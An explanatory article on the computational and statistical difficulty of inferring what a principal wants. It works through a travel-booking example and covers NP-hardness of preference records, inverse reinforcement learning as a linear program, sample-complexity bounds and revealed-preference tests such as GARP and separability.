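# How Hard It Is to Compute What a Principal Wants: Complexity Results for Preference Inference and Assistance

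## What does it mean for inferring a person's wishes to be computationally hard?

Preference inference is working out what a person wants from what they do, choose or say. It arises whenever one party acts for another without complete instructions. The party acting might be a travel agent, a carer, or a software agent with access to someone's calendar and credit card. The principal is the person whose wishes count, and the assistant is the agent that acts for the principal without knowing all of those wishes.

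Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. Its results on preference inference usually assume the assistant has a correct model of how the principal chooses, and often plenty of evidence as well. The remaining question is whether any method can turn that evidence into an answer in a reasonable time. Sometimes one can, but a small change in the set-up can make the same task intractable.

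### A trip with $k$ wishes

Suppose an assistant books a trip for a principal who has $k$ yes/no wishes, such as window seat or aisle, early flight or late, and hotel by the station or in the old town. The assistant knows the options but not the principal's answers. Each set of answers describes a different possible principal, so there are $2^k$ of them. For $k = 20$ that is 1,048,576, and for $k = 40$ about a trillion.

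If the assistant can ask about each wish directly, twenty questions settle the case of $k = 20$ and the computation is trivial. But the evidence is usually messier. Suppose the assistant has only a record of packages that the principal refused. Each package fixed three of the options and left the rest open, and the principal refuses a package exactly when at least one of its three fixed options goes against a wish. If the principal refuses "aisle seat, early flight, old-town hotel", the assistant learns that the principal wants at least one of a window seat, a late flight, and a hotel by the station, but can't tell which.

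Three quite separate obstacles can now keep the assistant from the right wish list.

One difficulty is identifiability. Several wish lists may fit the evidence, however much of it there is. Suppose the only airline on a route offers just window seats on late flights and aisle seats on early ones. A principal who wants a window seat on an early flight will refuse every offer, and so will one who wants an aisle seat on a late flight. Observing more refusals cannot distinguish the two principals, but asking a single direct question would.

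Sample complexity is the number of observations that an inference needs. Each accept-or-refuse response splits the remaining wish lists into two groups, so $m$ responses can distinguish at most $2^m$ lists. Identifying an arbitrary one of $2^{20}$ lists therefore takes at least twenty responses, and after five, at least one principal's list still shares a group with at least 32,767 others. A refusal of a three-option package is weak evidence because it excludes only the eighth of all lists that match the package on all three options.

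Even if the record singles out exactly one wish list, the assistant may have no quick way to find it. Checking every list against a thousand refusals takes about a billion checks when $k = 20$, which a laptop can do in seconds. When $k = 60$, the same method takes some 36,000 years at a billion checks a second. Computation gets less attention than data in the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from rewards. Karimi and Tan (2025) observe in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* that "efficiency" in that field often means statistical efficiency, the number of samples an algorithm needs.

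### Behaviour over time

A refused package is a single choice, but much of the literature studies sequences of choices, for which the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action. For the trip, a state might include what the assistant has booked so far and what is still on sale. The actions are to book, to cancel or to wait, and the transition probabilities include the chance that a fare sells out overnight. The reward measures how much the principal values each step.

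A policy is a rule that assigns to every state either an action or a probability for each action. Its value is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Planning computes a good policy from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it.

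In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the decision maker cannot see part of the state. It receives clues and keeps a probability distribution, called its belief, over the hidden part. The assistant faces a POMDP because the principal's wish list is hidden from it. With twenty wishes, the belief is a table of 1,048,576 probabilities, and every refusal changes the table. A good plan must also account for what the assistant will learn, since a question that takes time now may prevent a wrong booking later.

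Claims about running time in these models depend heavily on how one writes the model down. If an MDP is given as a table with a row for every state, linear programming finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the table, and in the simplest setting another linear program recovers a reward function from a policy. But $k$ yes/no features produce $2^k$ states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is too slow when $k$ is large. Karimi and Tan likewise ask for an algorithm polynomial in $d$, the number of features that describe a state and action, while the hard cases they construct have state spaces exponential in the cube root of $d$.

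### P, NP, coNP and PSPACE

Complexity classes sort yes/no problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that can be solved in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether any wish list fits a given record of refusals is in NP, because a fitting list is the proof.

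A yes-or-no question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is "Do all the wish lists that fit the record include a window seat?", since a single fitting list with an aisle seat instead proves that the answer is no. An assistant faces this question whenever it considers booking the window seat without asking.

PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Its typical problems involve two parties taking turns, and ask whether one can succeed whatever the other does. For example, can an assistant choose each question based on the principal's earlier replies so that the final booking is right whatever those replies are? PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP. In one standard model, helping someone whose goal is hidden is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class.

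Hardness proofs use reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates every instance of A, in polynomial time, into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would yield a fast algorithm for A. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the refusal-record problem. The input to 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The reduction creates one travel option for each variable and, for each clause, a refused package that fixes the clause's three options in the one way that makes the clause false. A wish list fits the resulting record if and only if it satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for the record problem would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP, because every problem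 in NP reduces to 3-SAT. This makes the record problem NP-hard, and since it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

Finding a list that fits the record is as hard as deciding whether one exists, so the yes/no question matters even if a real principal does have wishes and some list always fits. Suppose a method could find a fitting list in polynomial time whenever one exists. We could then answer the yes/no question for an arbitrary record by running the method for that long and checking its output. If the output fails the check, no list fits.

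### What a hardness result leaves open

An NP-hardness proof is about the worst case: unless P equals NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every input. The records in the reduction above come from arbitrary logical formulas, and a real traveller's history may look nothing like them. For example, if each refused package differed from a trip the principal liked in just one respect, every refusal would directly reveal a wish. Software for 3-SAT and related problems solves many large formulas from industry in moments but stalls on others, and we can't tell from NP-hardness which kind a given principal will produce. A claim about typical principals needs separate evidence, either a theorem about a stated distribution of cases or an experiment.

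Worst-case hardness can also disappear when some feature of the input stays small. Marx (2017), in *Parameterized Algorithms and Complexity*, expresses running time as a function of both the input size $n$ and a parameter $k$, instead of $n$ alone. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast. The refusal record problem is FPT when $k$ is the number of wishes, because exhaustive search takes $2^k$ passes over the record.

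Other parameters work better. Suppose there are 1,000 options and the principal departs from the usual choice on at most five of them. An algorithm can start from the usual choices and look for a refusal that they fail to explain. At least one of the three options in the refused package must change, so the algorithm tries changing each in turn, then repeats the search from each result without undoing earlier changes. The search branches at most three ways at each step and goes at most five levels deep, so it needs at most 364 passes over the record, whether there are 1,000 options or a million.

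Suppose instead that the principal wants five outings that don't clash with one another, chosen from a list of 1,000. Trying every set of five means checking about 8.25 trillion combinations, and no comparable trick is available. If we link every two outings that don't clash, the task becomes Clique, the problem of finding $k$ points in a network that are all linked to one another. Complexity theorists call a problem W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it in a way that keeps the parameter small, and they treat W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable.

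A third response to hardness is to accept an imperfect answer. An approximation factor is the share of the best achievable value that an efficient method guarantees. Suppose the assistant wants a wish list that explains as many refusals as possible. A list filled in by coin flips fails to explain a refusal only if it matches the refused package on all three options. The chance of that is one in eight, so the list explains seven eighths of the refusals on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any fixed share above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when some list explains every refusal. The factor of 7/8 applies only to the share of refusals explained, and the coin-flip list still gets only half of the principal's wishes right on average.

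### What the results assume

All of these hardness results are conditional, mainly on the unproved assumption that P does not equal NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's complexity theory blog (2026), gives reasons to believe it: many people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem and failed, and, more persuasively, one such algorithm would put all of NP in P. AI systems solved many open problems in the autumn of 2026, but as of November P versus NP was not among them (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Another Step Towards Optiland*), so the meaning of NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness has not changed. A polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would also give P = NP, so PSPACE-hardness is at least as strong a sign of intractability as NP-hardness.

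Some approximation limits have become stronger because they used to assume the unique games conjecture and now need only P ≠ NP. The conjecture held that approximating a certain kind of constraint puzzle is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof of it in October 2026 as part of a release of 722 manuscripts, and it is one of the results that Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) picked out in *Open No More*.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) went the other way. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It held that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ time, a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that an AI model had found. According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm runs in time

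$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also presents a deterministic algorithm with an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$, and the algorithm counts the solutions as well as finding out whether there are any. Both companies formalised their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

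This makes no practical difference to an assistant. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to one, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is at least 1 for every $n$ from 16 to 65,536, so the formula gives no saving in that range. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that even its faster version is exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

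After the refutation, "NP-hard" in these theorems should not be read as "needs exponential time". The record of three-option refusals is 3-SAT, which is NP-complete but has a subexponential algorithm. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard NP-hard network problems, among those that inherit subexponential algorithms, while problems that require a connected solution do not evidently benefit. The new method also does not help with Subset Sum or Travelling Salesman. Translating either problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables, as Fortnow and Gasarch point out, so the fastest known methods still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps for Subset Sum and $2^n$ for Travelling Salesman. In the trip example, if a package may fix any number of options, the record becomes general CNF-SAT, with clauses of any length. It is still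 unknown whether any algorithm for that problem can improve on $2^n$ by a constant factor in the exponent.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support, but they may still be true, and many can be recovered in slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into a target instance of size $L \approx s^2$. ETH would have ruled out $2^{o(\sqrt{L})}$ time for the target problem, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out $2^{O(L^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$.

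Karimi and Tan's paper, which predates the refutation of ETH, contains one result that depends on the hypothesis and one that doesn't. They study learners that can query a simulator at any state and action, in problems where every policy in a given class has a value function linear in known features. For a class of greedy policies, they prove without ETH that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in the class is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with a bias towards the better-scoring ones, they use the randomised version of ETH to derive a lower bound on running time that is nearly exponential in $d^{1/3}$. The deterministic 3-SAT algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes the randomised version, so this bound rests on a false assumption. A bound with a slightly smaller exponent can probably be proved instead, since Brunner and colleagues extend their framework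 to randomised algorithms and to approximation.

W[1]-hardness rests on another assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which says that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. ETH implies it, so refuting ETH removes one argument for it, but it may still hold because nobody has shown that FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes how closely the two assumptions are related. One precise variant of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that variant as well, so M[1] equals FPT, but W[1] may still be larger.

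A sharper lower bound for Clique has lost its support, however. Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of size $k$ in time $f(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, so trying all sets of $k$ points was essentially optimal. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only a fixed power of $n$, which leaves room for something like $n^{\sqrt{k}}$. For the five outings, the hardness classification survives, but the claim that exhaustive search is near-optimal needs a new premise. Szeider has proposed one, a separate hypothesis about cliques in a grid. Researchers still prove W[1]-hardness as before. *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (Siam, 2026) does so for a problem about simplifying logical formulas, and supports a second lower bound by showing that a faster algorithm would also beat the new 3-SAT algorithms.

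## When is it easy to recover a reward function from behaviour?

Finding a wish list that fits a record of refusals is NP-complete, but one version of preference inference can be solved in polynomial time. In this version, the assistant knows everything about an MDP except the rewards. It has a table with a row for every state, sees which action the principal takes in each one, and knows that the principal acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that a reward function makes a given policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities, so a linear program can find one.

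### The inequalities

Let the MDP have $n$ states and $m$ actions, and let the reward depend only on the state, so the reward function is a list $R$ of $n$ numbers. We relabel the actions in each state so that $a_1$ is always the one the principal takes. For each action $a$, row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of each next state after taking $a$ in state $s$. A reward received $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

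Write $V$ for the list of values of the principal's policy, one for each starting state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the state that follows:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state would improve it. The current state pays the same reward whatever the principal does, so only the value of the next state matters. In every state, $P_{a_1}V$ must be at least as large as $P_aV$ for every other action $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

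$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

The assistant can compute everything to the left of $R$. Each alternative action contributes one inequality per state, so there are $n(m-1)$ inequalities in $n$ unknowns. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that satisfies all of these inequalities. A world with 1,000 states and 5 actions yields 4,000 inequalities in 1,000 unknowns, which linear programming software can solve routinely.

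### Two hotels

Suppose a principal can sleep in hotel A, by the station, or hotel B, in the old town, and each day either stays or moves. The principal moves from A to B and then stays in B. The values of the two states are

$$V(B) = \frac{R(B)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V(A) = R(A) + \frac{\gamma R(B)}{1-\gamma},$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves $V(B) - V(A) = R(B) - R(A)$. In both hotels the principal's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A. Both inequalities therefore reduce to $R(B) \ge R(A)$.

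On a graph with $R(A)$ on one axis and $R(B)$ on the other, the feasible rewards fill a half-plane. They include the rewards of a principal who loves both hotels, one who hates both but hates A slightly more, and one who doesn't care at all and has a reward of zero everywhere. Watching the principal stay in B for another year would not rule out any of these rewards.

Other behaviour can narrow the set further. If the principal stays in whichever hotel they start in, the inequalities require both $V(A) \ge V(B)$ and $V(B) \ge V(A)$, so the two rewards must be equal.

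### Any feasible reward counts as an answer

The problem is easy partly because any reward function in the feasible set is an acceptable answer, and the zero reward is always in that set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, call finding one feasible reward trivial because the zero reward makes every policy optimal. An assistant that planned with the zero reward would rate every booking equally.

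When rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, we can generate members of the set without even solving a linear program. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and the discounted version is

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,V(s') - c(s,a).$$

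Here $V$ can be any list of state values, and $c(s,a)$ is zero for actions the principal takes and any non-negative penalty for the rest. For the two hotels, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$, $V(A) = 0$, $V(B) = 10$ and the penalties are 1. The formula gives $-1$ for staying in A, $+1$ for staying in B, $-9$ for moving from A to B, and $+9$ for moving back. A principal with these rewards dislikes the trip to the old town and would enjoy the return journey, but their best policy is still to go to the old town and stay there.

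### Rules for choosing one reward

In practice, algorithms add a rule to select one reward function from the set. Maximum-margin rules favour rewards under which the principal's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates the maximum-margin rule from Ng and Russell's linear program. The rule maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap between the principal's action and the next best one, minus $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards, with a cap on the size of each reward.

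With two hotels and a cap of 1, the program maximises

$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).$$

For any $\lambda$ below 2 the answer is $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$, and for any $\lambda$ above 2 it is zero everywhere. An assistant using the first answer would treat the station hotel as a place the principal dislikes, although the behaviour shows only that they don't prefer it to B. Komanduru and Honorio's own method requires a margin of at least 1 and minimises the total size of the rewards. This still leaves a tie in the hotel example, because $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and every point on the line between them have the same total.

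Maximum-entropy methods change the model of the principal instead. They assume that the principal chooses partly at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the value of each action. The size of the reward differences can then be inferred from how often the principal makes each choice. Suppose the principal chooses B on nine days out of ten, whichever hotel they woke up in. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a temperature (which sets how random the choices are) of 1, the log-odds $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ must equal $\gamma(R(B) - R(A))$. This gives $R(B) - R(A) \approx 2.44$, so the half-plane shrinks to a line. But doubling the temperature would double the inferred difference, so an assistant that doesn't know the temperature can't determine the scale of the rewards.

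### How many samples it takes

An assistant that doesn't know the transition probabilities must estimate them, and errors in the estimates carry over to the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of samples needed. In their model a task lasts $H$ steps, rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the learner can try any action in any state at any step and see which state follows. The algorithm must ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward function in the true set lies within $\varepsilon$ of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference at any state, action and step. On the hardest problems, the expected number of samples is at least of order

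$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ now count the states and actions. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

The theorem gives explicit constants. For 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the bound is about 8.7 million samples. Doubling the number of states raises it to about 33 million. Metelli and colleagues also show that sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves the same scaling up to logarithmic factors. However, the constants for uniform sampling are much larger, and its guarantee in the 100-state case requires about 3.9 trillion samples.

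This version of the theorem assumes that the assistant already knows the principal's policy, so it needs samples only to learn the transition probabilities. If it knows those too, it needs no samples.

Estimation can also be unstable when the assistant requires the reward to depend only on the state. Metelli and colleagues give an example where two sets of transition probabilities are as close as we like, but their feasible sets stay a fixed distance apart.

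Finding a single useful reward takes fewer samples than estimating the whole set. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward function, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, gives the principal's action a margin of at least $\beta$ over every alternative in every state. Their method then needs on the order of $(n^2/\beta^2)\log(nm)$ samples to find a reward that makes the principal's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. It doesn't cover the principal who stays in whichever hotel they start in, because no state-based reward makes that policy strictly best.

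Ordinary reinforcement learning also has to cope with unknown transition probabilities, so it is natural to ask how much extra the missing reward costs. Zhao and colleagues study an assistant that has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. For small $\varepsilon$, their polynomial-time algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^4 S\, C^\star \log \mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. $C^\star$ grows when the recordings give poor coverage of the behaviour on which the recovered reward will be tested, and $\log\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different rewards the algorithm must estimate at once. Apart from $\log \mathcal{N}$, the formula resembles the known rate for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

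That conclusion depends on how much of the feasible set one wants. For a shortlist of 1,000 candidates, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is at most about 7, but for the full set it can be roughly as large as $S$. The algorithm also lowers its reward estimates where it has little data. Without this correction, an assistant might plan to enter situations that are missing from the data because it had, by chance, overestimated their reward.

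### Imperfect demonstrators

The linear program still works when the principal makes mistakes, provided that the assistant knows how much worse than optimal the principal's behaviour can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a known upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. This bound is still a linear condition once the program includes the state values as extra unknowns. The feasible set contains the rewards that no demonstrator rules out. The program has $SA + S$ variables, and ordinary methods solve it in polynomial time.

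The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use just one. The error was the gap, measured under the recovered reward, between the best possible behaviour and the truly optimal behaviour, so a perfect score is zero. The error was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, going from 0.564 to 0.550. It fits a single reward to the pooled data, in which most demonstrators walk past most portals.

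Kim and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, with demonstrators who could each use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model scored the correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% over the different numbers of demonstrators, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get. Kim and colleagues set the suboptimality bounds by hand in these experiments. When the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but they acknowledge that more principled methods are needed.

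*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how quickly maximum-entropy methods improve with more demonstrations, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The excess risk is how much worse the recovered reward explains the behaviour than the best reward of this form. Earlier bounds on it shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations. The new bound shrinks as $1/n$, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times the demonstrations instead of a hundred. In a deterministic world, if the model of the principal is correct, the rate depends on $d$ and not on the number of states, and no method can estimate the weights substantially faster.

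Computation matters again when transitions are random. Maximum likelihood may then need fewer demonstrations than the convex alternative, but its optimisation problem is no longer convex, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting, even in simple worlds that fit in a table.

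### Rewards for a changed world

Ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to copy the principal in the same surroundings, as long as the reward it picks makes the principal's policy the only optimal one. Two of the hotel rewards above do this, the maximum-margin reward ($-1$ in A, $+1$ in B) and the one that gives $-9$ for moving to B and $+9$ for moving back. Suppose the old-town hotel starts overbooking, so that half of all attempts to stay there end with the guest back at A. Under the maximum-margin reward, the best policy is still to try to stay in B. Under the other reward, it is better to leave B every time and get the $+9$. The assistant can't tell from the principal's past behaviour which policy to follow.

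Demonstrations in several environments can settle such cases. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the assistant choose which environment the principal demonstrates in. Their algorithm first cycles through the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one likely to reveal most about the parts that remain uncertain. After the first cycle, the worst loss across the environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of environments.

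In a test with 100 random mazes, a variant without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In such an open maze, the simulated principal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

Some uncertainty about the reward may remain however many demonstrations are available. If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, Villin and colleagues' guarantee includes an error term that only a more varied set of environments could reduce.

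### When the table is too big

The linear program takes time polynomial in the number of states, which doubles with every yes/no feature. A description of a world with 40 such features may fit on a page or two, but the program has an unknown reward to solve for in each of about a trillion states. Its running time is therefore exponential in the length of the description.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the 40 features cuts the unknowns to 40. But there is still an inequality for every state and alternative action, and the coefficients come from inverting a matrix with a trillion rows. Even checking a proposed reward requires verifying that the principal's policy is optimal for it across all those states. Karimi and Tan's hardness result for greedy policies shows how hard planning can be in worlds with a short description but a vast number of states.

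Finding a reward function that fits the behaviour is easy in a world of any size, because the zero reward is always feasible. The problem gets harder when the assistant needs a useful reward function or the whole feasible set.

The number of samples needed is also an obstacle to recovering the whole set. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the number existing algorithms need can grow as fast as the square of the number of states, and lower bounds by Metelli and colleagues rule out an efficient method for large worlds unless the worlds are assumed to have some structure. A common assumption in reinforcement learning is that the world is a linear MDP, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of known features. Under this assumption, the number of samples that ordinary reinforcement learning needs often depends on the number of features instead of the number of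 states.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves that, even in a linear MDP, the number of samples needed to recover the feasible set (all the rewards under which the principal's behaviour is optimal) grows with the number of states. This holds even if the assistant can query a simulator anywhere and the principal never randomises. The principal's choice in each state adds new inequalities, and regularities in the transitions don't reveal what the principal would do in an unobserved state. An approach that needs fewer samples is to test one candidate reward at a time, by comparing the value of the principal's behaviour under that reward with the best value achievable. In a linear MDP the assistant can estimate both values without visiting every state, but it learns only about the candidates it tests.

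Continuous worlds, such as those of robots and cars, have infinitely many states, so the linear program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, make the program finite by building the unknown functions from a fixed list of simpler ones and enforcing only a random sample of the constraints. They add a normalisation condition to exclude trivial answers, such as a reward of zero everywhere, and bound how many sampled constraints suffice for an approximately correct answer with high probability.

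## Which added requirements make recovering preferences intractable?

Linear programming can recover rewards from a table because optimal behaviour can be written as linear inequalities. The same is true of shopping. Revealed preference theory in economics assumes that a principal who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable likes the chosen bundle at least as much. Checking whether some utility function (a rule that scores every bundle) fits a record of purchases takes polynomial time. But the problem can become NP-hard if the utility function must also have a particular structure, or if the record may contain a few mistakes.

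### Three purchases that form a cycle

Suppose a principal goes on one outing each weekend, and prices change from week to week.

| Weekend | Concert | Museum | Boat trip | Principal buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Concert |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Museum |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | Boat trip |

On weekend 1 the principal paid 20 for the concert when the museum cost only 10, so they prefer the concert to the museum. By the same reasoning, they prefer the museum to the boat trip and the boat trip to the concert. No two purchases contradict each other, but all three form a cycle that no utility function can fit.

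For a longer record, we can draw an arrow from each purchase to every other purchased bundle that would have cost no more at that purchase's prices. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any cycle in which at least one arrow points to a bundle that would have cost strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record satisfies GARP exactly when it fits a utility function under which having more is always better. Without the requirement that more is better, a constant utility function would fit every record, just as the zero reward fits all behaviour. Hal Varian gave a polynomial-time test for GARP in 1982.

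Afriat also gave an equivalent set of inequalities. For every pair of purchases $i$ and $j$, they require

$$U_i \le U_j + \lambda_j\, p_j\cdot(x_i - x_j), \qquad \lambda_j > 0,$$

where $x_j$ is the bundle, $p_j$ lists the prices at the time, $U_j$ is the utility of the bundle, and $\lambda_j$ is how much the principal valued an extra unit of money. The three weekends give

$$U_{\text{museum}} \le U_{\text{concert}} - 10\lambda_1, \quad U_{\text{boat}} \le U_{\text{museum}} - 10\lambda_2, \quad U_{\text{concert}} \le U_{\text{boat}} - 10\lambda_3.$$

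Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -10(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)$, which is impossible. A record of 1,000 purchases produces 999,000 inequalities in 2,000 unknowns, and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.

If two lists of numbers satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so does their average. Many extra requirements destroy this property because they force either/or choices, and the number of combinations of these choices can grow exponentially.

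The assistant may also learn very little from choices that pass Afriat's test. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two purchases, the share is about 82% with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share that fails shrinks exponentially as goods are added, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. Every cycle includes a step from a bundle bought when prices were higher on average, relative to income, to one bought when they were lower. The second bundle would have been affordable at the higher prices only if it was concentrated on goods that were still relatively cheap. When there are many goods, few ways of dividing a budget are that concentrated.

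### Separable preferences

An assistant that books travel may see only the principal's travel purchases. It can study them in isolation if the principal's preferences are separable, meaning the ranking of travel packages doesn't depend on what else the principal buys. Formally, the utility function has the form $v(u(z), o)$, where $z$ is the travel bundle and $o$ is everything else. In *Testing for separability is hard*, Echenique (2014) notes that every empirical study of consumption relies on some such assumption, usually without testing it. He proves that deciding whether a record of purchases fits a separable utility function is NP-complete.

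His proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. Each logical variable becomes a pair of small bundles that no purchase ranks directly, and the ranking of the pair represents whether the variable is true or false. Each clause becomes six purchases that reveal three chains of preferences. The chains join into a forbidden cycle only if the principal ranks all three of the clause's pairs in the directions that make the clause false. The same pair can appear in many clauses alongside different amounts of the other goods, and separability forces its ranking to be the same each time. A separable utility function therefore fits the purchases exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

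Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock had proved a similar result in 2011, but their construction needed more goods for longer formulas. Echenique's construction uses nine goods however long the formula is, so grouping purchases into a few broad categories doesn't remove the worst case.

A stronger assumption can make the test easy again. If utility is the sum of a concave function of the travel bundle and a concave function of everything else, Afriat's inequalities apply to each group of goods separately, with the same $\lambda_j$ in both, so the test is still a linear program. Under ordinary separability, the value of the travel bundle passes through a second function, and the corresponding inequalities contain products of unknowns.

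More data can help too. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), if we knew what the principal would buy at every combination of prices and income, we could test separability by checking whether a particular expression is zero everywhere, given a technical condition on how purchases respond to income. Echenique's construction, by contrast, depends on gaps in the record, meaning pairs of bundles that no purchase ranks.

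### Allowing for mistakes

Real purchase records usually contain cycles, so a strict test would reject almost everyone. A natural way to allow for mistakes is to discard as few purchases as possible so that the rest satisfy GARP. With the three outings, discarding any one purchase is enough, but the principal's favourite then depends on which one is discarded. It is the concert if weekend 3 is discarded, the museum if weekend 1 is, and the boat trip if weekend 2 is.

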